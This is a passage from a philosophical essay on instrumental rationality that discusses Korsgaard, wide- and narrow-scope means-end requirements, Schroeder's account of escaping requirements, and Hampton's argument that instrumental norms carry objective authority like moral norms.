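That explains why her lapse counts as a mistake, but it does not yet give her a reason to avoid it. Korsgaard argues that people cannot treat the standards of willing as optional. In her example, a device in your brain is controlling your decisions today. You decide to work, realize that the device must have caused that decision, and rebelliously go shopping instead, then realize that the device must have caused that too. Second-guessing the device cannot help you decide anything. To do anything at all, you must ignore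 it and decide as if you were free, and Korsgaard concludes that you must regard the principles of practical reason as binding on you.

The argument is persuasive against someone who doubts the authority of practical reason as a whole. It has less force in the case of the woman on the sofa, who may well regard the principle as binding and still not get up. Perhaps she needs no reason to get on her bike beyond her reasons for shopping. But if those reasons are poor, the threat to her agency does not give her a better one.

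### Whether the principle is itself hypothetical

Kant thought that categorical imperatives need a special defence and hypothetical ones do not. *How We Can Be Free* argues that he was wrong to treat them differently, partly because he compared them unevenly. He compared "you ought to exercise", which applies only to people who will to be healthy, with commands such as "make only promises that you intend to keep", which apply to everyone. But the full conditional, "if you will to be healthy, you ought to exercise", is also true of everyone with a body like ours, including people who do not care about their health. The general principle behind it, that one must take the means to the ends one wills, applies to every rational being regardless of what he wants. Korsgaard concludes that this principle "is not hypothetical at all".

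Thomas Hill disagrees, because he counts an imperative as hypothetical if it cannot tell a person what to do without information about that person's ends. The general principle is hypothetical by that definition. But the dispute is partly about what "hypothetical" means, since Hill accepts that any fully rational person would follow the principle and that its rationality does not depend on what people desire.

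Korsgaard then argues that the instrumental principle and the categorical imperative are "on a footing", because both follow from the idea that to act is to be a cause. To be a cause, a person must be effective, so she must take the means to her ends. The effects must also be her own doing, so she must act on principles that she regards as laws. Kant thought a perfectly rational being could work out how to satisfy his inclinations without ever suspecting that there was a moral law. If Korsgaard is right, though, nobody could be subject to the instrumental principle alone.

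Korsgaard acknowledges that Kant still had to prove that the principles we ought to treat as our own laws are ones we would accept as laws for anyone in our circumstances. Without that proof, a man could take looking after himself as his law, pursue it effectively, and be the cause of his actions in both respects. Even so, an instrumentalist cannot dismiss the categorical imperative merely because it binds people whatever they want, since the instrumental principle does too.

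Kong objects that Korsgaard's earlier work treats the instrumental principle and the moral law alike, which erases a distinction Kant needed. For Kant, the instrumental principle is analytic and the moral law is synthetic, meaning that it can't be established by analysing concepts alone. Korsgaard derives the instrumental principle from the concept of a rational agent. Kong argues that the moral law would then follow from the same concept and so would also be analytic. On Kong's reading, willing a particular end includes willing the means to it, whether the end is good or bad.

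Kong also fears that morality would lose its independent authority to criticize what people do in pursuit of their ends. G. A. Cohen gave the example of a Mafioso who has decided to kill someone and is in some way committed to the means. Korsgaard would say that the Mafioso's own willing commits him to universal law, and so to abandoning the murder. Kong prefers to say that the Mafioso's instrumental reasoning may be faultless and that morality condemns him on independent grounds.

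This is a plausible interpretation of Kant, and in *How We Can Be Free* Korsgaard says openly that she thinks Kant was mistaken. Kong's own account of the instrumental principle is less convincing. It bases the principle partly on theoretical reason, which people use to work out what causes what, and it explains failures to respond suitably to one's situation by a lack of awareness or experience. But the guest on the windowsill knows that the hotel is on fire and that the window is his only way out. Kong also appeals to standards of practical efficacy, which the guest certainly fails to meet, but this doesn't answer Korsgaard's original question of why such standards have any authority over him.

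## Bad ends and the scope of the means-end requirement

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill a rival, but he does not intend to kill anyone. He is incoherent in the same way as Broome's guest on the windowsill. But if people ought to intend the means they believe necessary to their ends, the ruler apparently ought to intend to murder his rival.

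Like Jo with the cleaver, the ruler would create a reason for a killing merely by intending an end that the killing serves. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and it is implausible even when the end is harmless. White, in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, imagines deciding, for no good reason, to rotate the square tiles in his bathroom by 90 degrees. He would have to tear them up, turn them and stick them down again, and the floor would look the same. If his decision gave him a reason to take each step, it would give him a reason to achieve the end, since the end consists of those steps.

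Someone might answer that he does have a reason, which we overlook because the project is so silly. White therefore adds a more general argument. Whether an end is worth adopting depends partly on what it will take to achieve it, so before deciding to stay in power, the ruler should have asked whether doing so was worth a murder. If the decision itself counted in favour of the murder, he would have needed to know what he would decide before he could answer that question.

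### Narrow and wide scope

The sentence "if you intend the end and believe the means necessary, you must intend the means" has two readings. Let E mean that the ruler intends to stay in power, B that he believes he will stay in power only if he intends the killing, and M that he intends the killing. R(…) means that rationality requires what is in the brackets.

The narrow-scope requirement is:

(E & B) → R(M)

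If the ruler has the end and the belief, then rationality requires him to intend the killing. The wide-scope requirement puts the whole conditional inside the brackets:

R((E & B) → M)

On the wide-scope reading, rationality requires that, if the ruler has the end and the belief, he intends the killing. This conditional is false only when he has the end and the belief but does not intend the killing, so the requirement forbids only that combination. He can satisfy it by intending the killing, giving up the end or giving up the belief.

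The narrow-scope requirement leads to the bad conclusion in a few steps.

1. If the ruler has the end and the belief, rationality requires him to intend the killing: (E & B) → R(M).
2. He has both: E & B.
3. So rationality requires him to intend the killing: R(M).
4. People ought to do whatever rationality requires of them.
5. So the ruler ought to intend the killing.

With the wide-scope requirement, step 3 does not follow. To get from R((E & B) → M) and E & B to R(M), we need a further rule, factual detachment, by which rationality requires q whenever p is true and rationality requires that if p then q. Many philosophers reject this rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on structural rationality.

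Factual detachment gives the wrong result in the ruler's case. "If E and B, then M" is logically equivalent to "if B and not M, then not E". The ruler has the belief and lacks the intention to kill, so factual detachment would also imply that rationality requires him to give up his end. He would have to both intend the killing and give up his intention to stay in power, although either change alone would make him coherent.

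John Broome and R. Jay Wallace are the best-known recent defenders of the wide-scope requirement, which Thomas Hill (1973) and Stephen Darwall (1983) defended earlier. All of them can say that the ruler is irrational without saying that he ought to intend the killing. He ought to give up his end, but the reason is that murder is wrong.

A defender of narrow scope could make the weaker claim that the ruler has *a* reason to intend the killing, which much stronger reasons outweigh. Way, in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, argues that this is too weak to explain what is wrong with incoherence. Suppose a woman at a fair intends to ride the rollercoaster and believes she must stand in line, but does not intend to stand in line. She has definitely gone wrong. Yet people often fail to do things they have some reason to do, usually without going wrong.

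Another response is to keep the narrow-scope requirement and reject step 4, as Niko Kolodny does. He thinks cases like the ruler's show that people do not always have reason to do what rationality requires.

### Whether this answers Korsgaard

Korsgaard concluded that nobody can be required to take the means to their ends unless there are also requirements about ends. The wide-scope requirement looks like a counterexample. People can break it, as the ruler does, as long as their ends are not just whatever their conduct reveals. It also applies to people whose ends have no rational authority.

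Suppose that Kant's doctor and poisoner both get distracted, so that the doctor does not intend to prepare the medicine and the poisoner does not intend to prepare the poison. Brunero points out in *Rationality and Normativity* that the poisoner is also at fault for having an end he ought not to have. The wide-scope requirement explains the fault they share without assuming that healing is a better end than poisoning.

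Beliefs work similarly. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ali believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he himself cannot fly. These beliefs are inconsistent, which is a fault even if he has no good evidence for any of them. It is hard to see why means-end incoherence would be a fault only when the end is good.

Korsgaard could answer that beliefs have a standard to meet. Many philosophers, as she notes in *The Activity of Reason*, would say that belief aims at truth, and Ali's beliefs cannot all be true. An instrumentalist recognizes no comparable standard for ends. But the ruler's intention will fail if he does not carry it out, whether or not we think he should have had it.

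She could also point out that defenders of wide scope have conceded her conclusion as she worded it. She said that there is no requirement *to take the means* without required ends, and the wide-scope requirement never requires anyone to take the means, because giving up the end always satisfies it. When someone really must take the means, there usually seems to be an end that they ought to have. In White's example, a parent ought to enrol her child in school, even if she has no intention of educating the child, because she ought to see that the child gets an education.

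This is a real concession, but an instrumentalist can accept it. The wide-scope requirement still lets him say, as he wanted to, that the guest on the windowsill is irrational and that no ultimate end is irrational.

Korsgaard's better rejoinder is that an agent who may drop any end once the means become unpleasant is never held to anything. Suppose Howard sees the needle and sincerely stops intending to live. He now satisfies the wide-scope requirement as fully as if he had accepted the injection. Someone could drop each end as soon as it became tedious or frightening and never be incoherent. Korsgaard would say that a person so easily "derailed by timidity, idleness, or depression" never really wills an end.

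Adding times to the requirement could hold Howard to his end, but it would also hold the ruler to his murder. The requirement would be that Howard either not have intended at breakfast to live or intend the injection at noon. At noon, he can no longer change what he intended at breakfast, so he can comply only by intending the injection. We avoided concluding that the ruler ought to kill because he is free to drop his end, and Howard has the same freedom.

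It may be better to add a separate requirement not to abandon intentions arbitrarily. Broome, Bratman and Brunero have defended requirements of this kind. Howard would break this requirement by giving up on life because of a needle, but the ruler could give up power without breaking it, since the need for a murder is an excellent reason to do so.

But an instrumentalist would have trouble saying this. If he thinks the wrongness of murder gives anyone a good reason to drop an end, he is criticizing ends. If he thinks people have good reason to drop an end only when doing so serves their other ends, then a ruler who cares about nothing but power would be dropping his end arbitrarily. Assuming the evidence supports the ruler's belief about the rival, the ruler could then satisfy both requirements only by intending the killing.

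So Korsgaard seems right that the wide-scope requirement does not by itself require people to keep their ends. It still has some force, because many people who fail to take the means have not dropped the end, like the guest, who still intends to live while he sits singing.

### Ends that someone cannot give up

Now suppose the ruler is so obsessed with power that he cannot stop intending to keep it, and that he cannot give up his belief about the rival either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* presents Kieran Setiya's argument, which draws on earlier work by Patricia Greenspan, that the bad conclusion then follows again.

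1. The ruler ought to give up the end, give up the belief or intend the killing.
2. He is unable to give up the end or the belief.
3. So intending the killing is a necessary means to doing what he ought to do.
4. If someone ought to do something, he ought to take any necessary means to it.
5. So the ruler ought to intend the killing.

Step 4 is a principle of transmission, and such principles face puzzles like the earlier one about the professor who would never write his review. Broome offered a similar case in reply to this argument. You ought to see the doctor, and you can do so only by taking the day off work. But if you took the day off, you would watch television and never go, so perhaps it is not true that you ought to. Way answers that we can limit step 4 to means that are necessary and sufficient. Taking the day off is not sufficient for seeing the doctor, but intending the killing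 is sufficient for making the ruler coherent, so the argument still works.

Michael Bratman, who thinks that people have reason to be coherent because they have reason to govern themselves, rejects step 1 in cases like this. If the ruler cannot revise his end, he cannot govern himself in this matter, so he has no reason to be coherent. Bratman accepts that the ruler would still be *irrational* if he remained incoherent. Brunero objects that a person may not know that he cannot revise an end. If the ruler deliberates carefully and decides on the killing, unaware that he could not have decided to step down, he seems to be governing himself. He would then still have Bratman's reason to be coherent, and it would count in favour of the killing.

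Way's own solution depends on a distinction between two kinds of reason for an attitude. In a puzzle devised by Gregory Kavka, a billionaire offers you a million dollars for intending to drink a toxin that will make you ill, whether or not you actually drink it. The prize is a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but not to drink it. Philosophers call such reasons state-given, because they come from the benefits of having the attitude. The illness is an object-given reason against the intention, because it concerns what you would be intending to do.

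Way argues that object-given reasons do not pass from one attitude to another that is a means to it. Harry has good reason to give money to charity, and so has an object-given reason to intend to give it. But he is unable to intend to give unless he also intends to tell all his colleagues about it. He would give the money before he had a chance to tell anyone, so telling his colleagues would not help the charity and would only irritate them. He therefore has no object-given reason to intend to tell them.

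If our reason to be coherent is object-given, it does not pass to the ruler's intention to kill either, and step 4 fails. Way thinks it is object-given. If the woman at the fair asks why she should either stand in line or forget about the ride, the natural answer is that she cannot ride without standing in line. This is a fact about the ride and the line, not about the benefits of being coherent.

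Way uses the same distinction to handle the case of an evil demon who will kill you unless you are means-end incoherent. The threat gives you a powerful state-given reason to be incoherent, and Way is inclined to think that you then ought to be. But you would still be irrational, just as it is irrational to intend to drink the toxin even when the prize makes the intention worth having.

This seems to be the best reply to the argument about unalterable ends, because Harry's case gives us a reason to reject step 4 for attitudes, and that reason does not depend on anything about instrumental rationality. But anyone who gives this reply must accept that the mere fact that one thing is necessary for another can count against a combination of intentions.

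Joseph Raz raised a related problem that arises even when people can revise their ends. He holds that if we have reason to do something, we have reason to do whatever will bring it about. The ruler could become coherent in three ways, so any reason to be coherent would give him a reason for each, including intending the killing. Broome replies that killing yourself would end your hunger pangs, but your reason to relieve them does not give you a reason to kill yourself. Raz answers that you do have such a reason, and that mentioning it sounds absurd only because other reasons outweigh it so heavily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who finds this convincing can also say that the ruler would have a reason to intend the killing, but one so badly outweighed that it is not worth mentioning.

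### Complying and escaping

Suppose the ruler dislikes the idea of murder but likes being in power, so he talks himself into believing that his rival is harmless. He is now coherent and satisfies the wide-scope requirement just as well as if he had decided to step down. The symmetry objection to this requirement is that these two ways of becoming coherent are not equally rational.

Defenders of wide scope reply that other requirements govern what people may base their attitudes on. The ruler breaks one of these by dropping a belief because it was inconvenient. This seems a good answer. Similarly, someone who pays a debt with stolen money has still paid the debt, and we can criticize the theft separately.

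Way's version of the requirement avoids even the appearance of a problem, because it moves the belief outside the brackets:

B → R(E → M)

If the ruler believes the killing is necessary for staying in power, rationality requires him either to intend the killing or not to intend to stay in power. If he talks himself out of that belief, the requirement no longer applies to him, so he has not complied with it.

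Some philosophers also object that giving up the *end* still counts as complying. In *Hypothetical Imperatives*, Schroeder (2012) uses a New York law against turning right at a red light to explain the difference between complying with a requirement and escaping it. A driver who waits for the light to change complies with the law. A driver who leaves the state before turning right on red doesn't break the law, but he escapes it rather than complying with it. It would be strange to describe the law as requiring every driver in the world either to be outside New York or to refrain from turning right on red, because New York has no authority over drivers in Cairo.

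Schroeder finds the wide-scope requirement just as strange, because it applies to every rational agent, whatever they intend or believe. He asks what could have authority over all of them. On his reading, Kant found hypothetical imperatives easier to explain because they presuppose that a person has a certain end, and her having that end can explain why the imperative binds her. If Schroeder is right, a requirement that presupposes nothing about a person's ends is as hard to explain as a categorical imperative.

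A defender of wide scope might make only the more modest claim that people who are means-end incoherent are not entirely as they ought to be. Schroeder replies that nobody disputes this. In the same sense, a woman who ought to post a letter will not do everything she ought to do unless she either posts it or burns it. But she does not fulfill any obligation by burning it. The defender of wide scope needs the stronger claim to say that the ruler *complies* with something by giving up power.

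Schroeder proposes that people have authority over themselves. By willing an end, the ruler commits himself to taking whatever means he believes necessary, and he can release himself from the commitment by ceasing to will the end. In symbols:

E → R(not-B or M)

This resembles Korsgaard's own account of willing, and it lets people escape the requirement by giving up the end. But while the ruler still intends to stay in power, the requirement obliges him either to intend the killing or to drop a belief that may be well supported. Schroeder suggests that Kant thought this authority had limits. Just as the New York legislature can regulate traffic but cannot make voters pay a poll tax, people cannot require themselves to lie. Presumably they cannot require themselves to commit murder either.

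If so, the ruler's commitment is void, and he has not failed to live up to it. But then the distracted poisoner has not failed to live up to a commitment either, and we can no longer explain what he has in common with the doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar objection to the suggestion, which Schroeder has also explored, that Kant thought no one could, strictly speaking, *will* an immoral end.

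Scholars also dispute which reading fits Kant. Hill argued that on a narrow reading, a hypothetical imperative could command the same immoral means that the categorical imperative forbids, so reason would contradict itself. Schroeder argued for a narrow reading, claiming that a requirement on every rational agent fits neither Kant's distinction between the two kinds of imperative nor his attempt to derive hypothetical imperatives from the concept of willing an end. Simon Rippon defended the wide reading against these objections in 2014. Schroeder's reading makes better sense of why Kant found hypothetical imperatives so easy to explain, but Hill's fits the example of the doctor and the poisoner better.

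In any case, Schroeder's proposal does not remove the puzzle about authority. If the ruler asked why he has to live up to his own commitments, we could not answer that he has committed himself to doing so, because he could ask the same question about that commitment.

### What reason there is to be coherent

People can ignore plenty of requirements. Fashion requires that you not wear socks with sandals, as Brunero remarks, but you may have no reason to care. Kolodny and Raz think that, in general, people have no reason to be coherent as such.

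Kolodny argues that coherence does not always do any good. The ruler could become coherent by deciding to kill his rival, but everyone would be better off if he stayed incoherent. Coherence also does not seem worth having for its own sake, and Kolodny finds it outlandish to rank "psychic tidiness" alongside pleasure, friendship and knowledge. A disposition to be coherent may be useful, but a reason to have a disposition need not be a reason to act on it every time. The same objection applies to Korsgaard's appeal to the survival of agency.

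Sylvan observes in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* that Raz's objections to the means-end requirement turned out to be special cases of broader worries about coherence. If we doubt that the ruler has a reason to be coherent, we should also ask what reason Ali has to make his beliefs consistent, beyond his reasons for and against each belief.

Kolodny and Raz still have to explain why means-end incoherence always looks like a mistake. They suggest that an incoherent person always has an end or a belief she ought not to have, or lacks an intention she ought to have. The ruler ought not to intend to stay in power, and the distracted doctor ought to intend to prepare the medicine. On this view, incoherence is a reliable sign of one of these other mistakes, but it does not violate a separate requirement of coherence.

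Brunero has a good counterexample. He intends to improve his department's web page, which is worthwhile but optional. He believes, on good evidence, that he must contact Tech Support immediately to do so, but he does not intend to contact them. His end is permissible, his belief is reasonable, and he has no duty to contact Tech Support, so none of the three is a mistake, but he is still plainly incoherent.

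One response is that once he intends to improve the page, he has more reason to contact Tech Support, because the rest of the project is now likely to follow. This response has some merit. White describes choosing between visiting his friend Gilly, who lives north of the river, and seeing an exhibition to the south. Crossing the river is pointless unless he is going to see Gilly. On this account, if he chose Gilly despite having much better reasons to see the exhibition, his choice would give him more reason to cross the river than to go south. White objects that this is a milder form of bootstrapping. He proposes instead that his reason is for crossing the river *in order to see Gilly*. The strength of that reason depends on how good it would be to see her, and it is not a reason to walk across the bridge pointlessly.

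Kolodny also tries to explain why people feel pressure to be coherent. When we call someone irrational, he says, we point out what she already believes she has conclusive reason to do. But suppose a woman intends to kill her boss and knows she ought to give up this intention. She believes she can kill him only if she intends to poison the office coffee, and she forms that intention. She has acted against her own judgment, yet she seems to have corrected one fault. Kolodny's explanation doesn't account for this correction.

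Raz compares rational capacities to eyesight. Incoherence shows that someone's capacities are not working properly, just as blurred vision shows that her eyes are not. Working capacities are generally good to have, but this does not give the ruler a reason to be coherent today. The comparison is helpful, but people who notice that they are incoherent usually feel that they have to change something, not merely that they are functioning badly.

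Other philosophers have tried to find a reason to be coherent. Bratman holds that we have reason to govern ourselves, which explains why coherence might matter on each occasion, since every instance of incoherence is a failure of self-governance. But this depends on self-governance being worth having whatever a person uses it for, and it is not obvious that the ruler has any reason to govern himself in pursuing the murder he intends. A strict instrumentalist could appeal to this value only if people happened to want to govern themselves.

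In later work, Way points to wasted effort to explain why means-end incoherence is irrational. Someone who intends an end keeps track of her progress and stays ready to take the means. If she will not take a necessary means, that effort is wasted. An instrumentalist might like this explanation, since the effort could have served the person's other ends. But an example from Way's earlier paper counts against it. Suppose you intend to see a show that starts in an hour, a thousand miles away. You may waste time and money trying to get there, but the waste would not matter if a billionaire paid you enough for having the intention. It would still be irrational to intend something you knew you could not do. Means-end incoherence also seems irrational even when the waste does not matter, so wasted effort cannot be the whole explanation.

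Alex Worsnip argues that considerations of coherence give us reasons to deliberate in certain ways. When the ruler deliberates, he should not treat staying in power without intending the killing as one of his options, since he believes it is impossible. Worsnip thinks it is fitting to leave such combinations out of deliberation. This explains how a reason to be coherent could affect someone's deliberation without counting in favour of any one of his attitudes. A sceptic like Kolodny may still ask why this is fitting, and Worsnip does not derive it from anything more basic.

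Brunero explains incoherence by what would make each attitude succeed. The ruler's belief that he will stay in power only if he intends the killing succeeds if it is true, and his intention to stay in power succeeds if he stays in power. As long as he does not intend the killing, either his belief is false or his intention will fail. This gives instrumentalists a reply to Korsgaard's objection that ends have no standard comparable to truth. We don't have to decide whether the ruler ought to have these attitudes to see that they cannot all succeed. But this does not give him a reason to become coherent, since it would be good if his intention failed.

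None of these proposals clearly shows that everyone always has a reason to be coherent. But breaking the wide-scope requirement can still be a real fault in the guest and the ruler, which is enough to block Korsgaard's inference. The requirement does not favour healing over poisoning or living over dying, and someone can be subject to it and break it even if none of his ends is one he ought to have.

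An instrumentalist who accepts the means-end requirement must also accept that it applies to people whatever they desire. The guest on the windowsill would be no less irrational if he said he had no wish to be coherent. *Against All Reason?* argues in its abstract that once we accept one norm of this kind, there seems to be no principled reason to exclude others. That goes too far, because an instrumentalist can reply that we can recognize incoherence without judging anyone's ends, but can't require people to care about strangers without judging their ends. Still, the instrumentalist can no longer say that every requirement of practical reason depends on what a person wants, and Hampton's argument starts from that concession.

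## Hampton's argument that instrumental norms are not instrumental

Suppose a firefighter shouts to the guest on the windowsill that he is being irrational, and the guest shouts back that he has never wanted to be rational. Most of us would stand by the criticism, and so would most instrumentalists. In *The Authority of Reason*, Hampton (1998) argued that instrumentalists who do so rely on the same kind of authority that they find mysterious in morality. She had already made part of the case in the paper *On Instrumental Rationality*. Hampton died in 1996, leaving two chapters of the book as sketches, and Richard Healey edited it for publication.

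Her opponents are naturalists, who think we should believe only in things that have a place in a scientific account of the world. According to her chapter *Instrumental Reasons* (1998), they object to the idea that reason could set people's ends because science has found no ends that reason compels people to pursue whether or not they are motivated to, and no human faculty that could detect such ends. The philosopher J. L. Mackie called things with this built-in power to prescribe "queer". So they reject "Help the person who is drowning, whatever you want", but accept "If you intend to live, go through the window", because they think its force depends only on the guest's psychology and the layout of the hotel.

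### What makes authority objective

For Hampton, a norm has authority over someone if it gives that person a reason to act, even when other reasons outweigh that reason or the person dislikes or ignores it. Horgan and Timmons (2018), in *Gripped by authority*, illustrate this with a scene from Ian McEwan's novel *Amsterdam*. A composer walking in the Lake District sees a man attacking a woman. He is about to work out a melody he needs for his symphony, so he hurries away. As Horgan and Timmons read the scene, he knows even as he leaves that he has a compelling reason to help her.

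Hampton then contrasts two explanations of where authority comes from. Riders in dressage competitions, for example, must braid their horses' manes. We can fully explain this rule's authority over them by describing how the sport came to have it and how riders came to care about it. Hampton calls this a psycho-social explanation. Etiquette and the rules of baseball have the same kind of authority, and someone who cares nothing for dressage can ignore the rule about manes.

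A norm with objective authority would give people reasons whatever their psychology or society was like. They could discover this authority and act for its sake, but they could not remove it by changing their beliefs or customs. Hampton calls such norms inescapable, though people can still break them. If the norm that the composer ignored has objective authority, it still applied to him as he walked away.

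She also thinks that objective authority is close to what having a reason feels like, but this doesn't show that any norm has such authority. Horgan and Timmons accept her description of the experience but argue that moral judgments can have this character even if there are no moral facts. So the case against naturalists has to start from their own judgments about people like the guest.

### The argument from authority

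The argument runs as follows.

1. Instrumentalists hold that people ought to take effective means to their ends.
2. They apply this "ought" to people whatever those people desire, including people who have no desire to be rational.
3. If a norm applies to people whatever they desire, its authority does not come from their desires.
4. So the authority of the instrumental norm does not come from desires. It does not come from custom either, since the guest would still be irrational in a society that admired singing on windowsills.
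5. So the instrumental norm has objective authority.
6. Naturalists reject moral norms because moral norms claim objective authority.
7. So naturalists who accept the instrumental norm rely on the kind of authority that they give as their reason for rejecting moral norms.

An instrumentalist will probably object to the third step by saying that the guest ought to go through the window because he wants to live, even if he doesn't want to be rational.

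Hampton can answer that the guest's desire to live explains why the norm directs him to the window and not to the wardrobe, but not why anyone with a desire ought to do what would satisfy it. The woman who intends to shop ought to get on her bike for the same general reason, although her end is different. In a passage that Schroeder quotes, Hampton writes that hypothetical imperatives have "the same mysterious objectivity" as the categorical imperative. She adds that their force depends at least partly on "some antecedent categorical imperative", which helps to define instrumental rationality. In the guest's case, this would be the command to take the means to his ends, whatever they are.

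The instrumentalist could still deny that any general command lies behind the particular ones, as *Against All Reason?* does. Otherwise, he has to explain the authority of the general command.

Giving the guest a desire to be rational would not help. If the norm applied only to people with that desire, he could escape it by not caring, which is what he tried to do when he shouted at the firefighter. And if he came to want to be rational, he would merely have a second end. Going through the window would then be a means to being rational as well as to staying alive, but he does not take the means to his ends.

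The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this problem with a story by Lewis Carroll, in which a Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but will not accept the conclusion. Achilles persuades him to accept a further premise, that if the first premises are true then so is the conclusion, but the Tortoise still does not draw the conclusion. Achilles could go on adding premises forever, because the Tortoise does not apply the rule of inference, and accepting the rule as a premise is not the same as applying it. Similarly, wanting to be rational does not replace taking the means to one's ends.

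The comparison supports Hampton against the view that the instrumental norm gets its authority from a desire to comply, but it doesn't prove that the authority is objective. Taking the means to one's ends may be a disposition people have rather than a further end. Someone can then ask why people ought to exercise that disposition, and describing human psychology doesn't seem to answer that question.

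A naturalist can do without objective authority by treating the instrumental norm like the rule about manes. Hampton associates this approach with Allan Gibbard, who explained judgments of rationality in terms of the norms people accept. In her chapter *Instrumental Reasoning and the Methodology of Science* (1998), she grants that this is the only account she has considered that suits naturalism, but she objects that it turns our judgments of practical reason into errors. When we call the guest irrational, we seem to mean more than that he has broken a norm we happen to accept.

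Some naturalists will accept that. But if a psycho-social explanation is good enough for the instrumental norm, it is hard to see why it isn't good enough for moral norms. If it is good enough for both, the naturalist loses this reason to call the instrumental norm respectable and moral norms queer.

### Norms for ordering ends

Hampton also argues that instrumental reasoning depends on norms about ends. We cannot work out what would best serve a person's good until we have determined which desires are part of that good and how they rank, and we cannot determine this from a principle about means.

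Suppose a man wants to be healthy but also wants a cigarette after dinner. At the table, his desire to smoke has a strength of 8 and his desire for health 5, but over the past month they have averaged 2 and 6. Lighting the cigarette is the means to one end, and refraining is the means to the other. He ought to smoke if we rank his ends by their strength tonight, but not if we rank them by their average strength.

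To choose between these rankings on instrumental grounds, he would have to ask which serves his ends better, and he can't answer that without already having ranked his ends. Measured by tonight's strengths, going by tonight's strengths is better, because it gets him something worth 8 instead of 5, but measured by the averages, going by the averages is better, because it gets him 6 instead of 2. Each ranking is best by its own measure, so he can't justify either as a means.

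Pauer-Studer (2007), in *Instrumental Rationality Versus Practical Reason*, finds a similar gap in the economists' idea that a rational person pursues his own advantage. Its defenders often rely on how obvious the instrumental principle is. But the principle is neutral about ends, so the claim that people should pursue their own advantage needs a separate justification.

This is a good argument against a strict instrumentalist. But a Humean who also holds the desire-based reasons thesis can say, as Sinhababu would, that the smoker ought to go by his standing desires, and admit that this is not advice about means.

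### How the argument differs from Korsgaard's

Humeans could answer Korsgaard's main charge by distinguishing a person's ends from the person's conduct. That answer does not affect Hampton's argument, because she can agree that Howard violates the instrumental principle when he refuses the injections. She asks why he ought to comply with it, given that he may not care whether he does. Hubin suspects that a question of this kind also lay behind Korsgaard's charge, and he answers that the norm needs no ground.

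Hampton and Korsgaard also reach different conclusions. Korsgaard holds that there can be no requirement to take the means unless there are norms directing people to certain ends. Hampton's argument from authority doesn't imply this. If it works, instrumental and moral norms are equally problematic for a naturalist, which might be true even if no end had any rational authority. Her argument about ordering ends does lead to norms for ends, but the smoker's case shows that these norms can require very little, since a rule for ranking a person's desires doesn't give him new ones.

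Hampton's claim that the instrumental norm is not itself instrumental means that people must follow it for some reason other than that doing so serves their ends. An instrumentalist could accept this and still hold that rationality requires only that everyone, whatever they want, take the means to their ends. But he could not defend this position by saying that all rational authority comes from desires, which is the only defence many instrumentalists have.

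Hampton and Korsgaard agree that Kant was wrong to think hypothetical imperatives are easier to explain than categorical ones. Korsgaard tries to explain both by appeal to what it is to will an end. Hampton hoped instead for a theory of objective authority that would no longer be naturalist in the usual sense.

### Whether the two kinds of norm stand or fall together

Philosophers call the argument from objective authority a companions-in-guilt argument. Such an argument defends something suspect by pointing out that something nobody suspects has the same feature. This one defends morality by pointing out that the instrumental norm also has objective authority.

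A naturalist can respond by giving up both, which may have been Hume's own view. The naturalist would then have to stop calling the guest irrational, or mean by it only that the guest's behaviour is unusual or likely to end badly. Hampton accepts that this position is consistent. She is arguing against people who thought they could keep instrumental reason without adding to their metaphysics.

The naturalist can instead accept that the instrumental norm has objective authority and ask for separate proof of any moral norm. Suppose a man refuses to believe in ghosts because he thinks nothing can pass through a wall. When he learns that neutrinos can, he has to drop that argument, but he doesn't have to start believing in ghosts. Similarly, if the instrumental norm has objective authority, then such authority is possible, and a naturalist can no longer reject moral norms just because they are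 supposed to have it, though it remains an open question whether there are any such norms.

This seems to me the right verdict on the companions-in-guilt step. It removes an objection to morality without supplying an argument for it.

Part of the objection remains. Naturalists were troubled both by the power to prescribe and by the special insight people would need to discover what their ends should be. We need that insight to conclude that an indifferent bystander must rescue a stranger, but not to see that the guest is incoherent, especially if the requirement has wide scope.

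Hampton could reply that it is easy to notice a combination of attitudes but hard to discover that the guest *ought* to change it. That is a fair reply, and it makes the guest's case and the bystander's more alike than naturalists tend to assume. But the bystander's case raises the same difficulty about "ought" and also involves a judgment about ends.

### The comparison with logic

Mintoff (1998) replied directly to Hampton in *Defending Instrumental Reason*. He argued that the authority of instrumental norms is no more problematic than that of the norms people follow when they deduce a conclusion from premises, and he considers these deductive norms more respectable than moral ones.

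Mintoff makes the same comparison for motivation. Hampton had claimed that we can explain how instrumental norms move people only in the non-natural way we would need for moral norms. Mintoff answers that we can explain entirely naturalistically how norms of deduction move people to draw conclusions, that an analogous explanation works for how people are moved to take the means to their ends, and that moral reasoning differs from both.

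Carroll's story makes the comparison more plausible because the Tortoise and the guest go wrong in such similar ways. Each lacks only the willingness to take the last step, and another premise or desire would not help either of them.

But Hampton could accept the comparison and use it against the naturalist. The rule that the Tortoise ignores also applies to people whatever they want, and the Tortoise would not be excused for saying that he had no interest in being logical. If that is right, deduction has objective authority too, and Mintoff has only found another norm that should worry a naturalist. Explaining why people draw conclusions does not remove the worry, because it does not explain why they ought to draw them. Korsgaard made the same complaint about causal accounts of why people take the means to their ends.

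Hampton gives a further answer in her chapter on the methodology of science. Naturalists think that we ought to believe scientists and not astrologers. If this is true only because our culture has taught us to defer to scientists, then someone from a culture that defers to astrologers makes no mistake in believing them. If it is true whatever our culture has taught us, then scientific method has objective authority. Hampton concludes that any argument from science against objective authority refutes itself, because anyone who makes it relies on the authority they are denying.

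A sceptic can escape this objection by assuming for the sake of argument that scientific method has objective authority, using the method to show that nothing has such authority, and concluding that the assumption was false. Mathematicians argue this way when they refute a hypothesis by deriving a contradiction from it. But the sceptic then can't claim that we ought to accept the conclusion because science supports it, which is what most naturalists want to say.

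A naturalist might prefer to say that we should trust scientists because their methods work. Their predictions come true more often, and their bridges stay up. This is a reason for people who want these results and ought to take the means to them. The argument therefore bases the authority of science on the instrumental norm, whose authority was the original question.

So Hampton has a strong reply to naturalists who deny that objective authority exists. She has a weaker one to Mintoff, who claimed that moral norms are worse off than logic but instrumental norms are not. Her argument about science gives naturalists a reason to accept objective norms of inference, because they cannot do science without relying on them. But they can do physics without accepting that they must help strangers, so the argument does not give them the same reason to accept moral norms.

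## Humean accounts of the authority of instrumental norms
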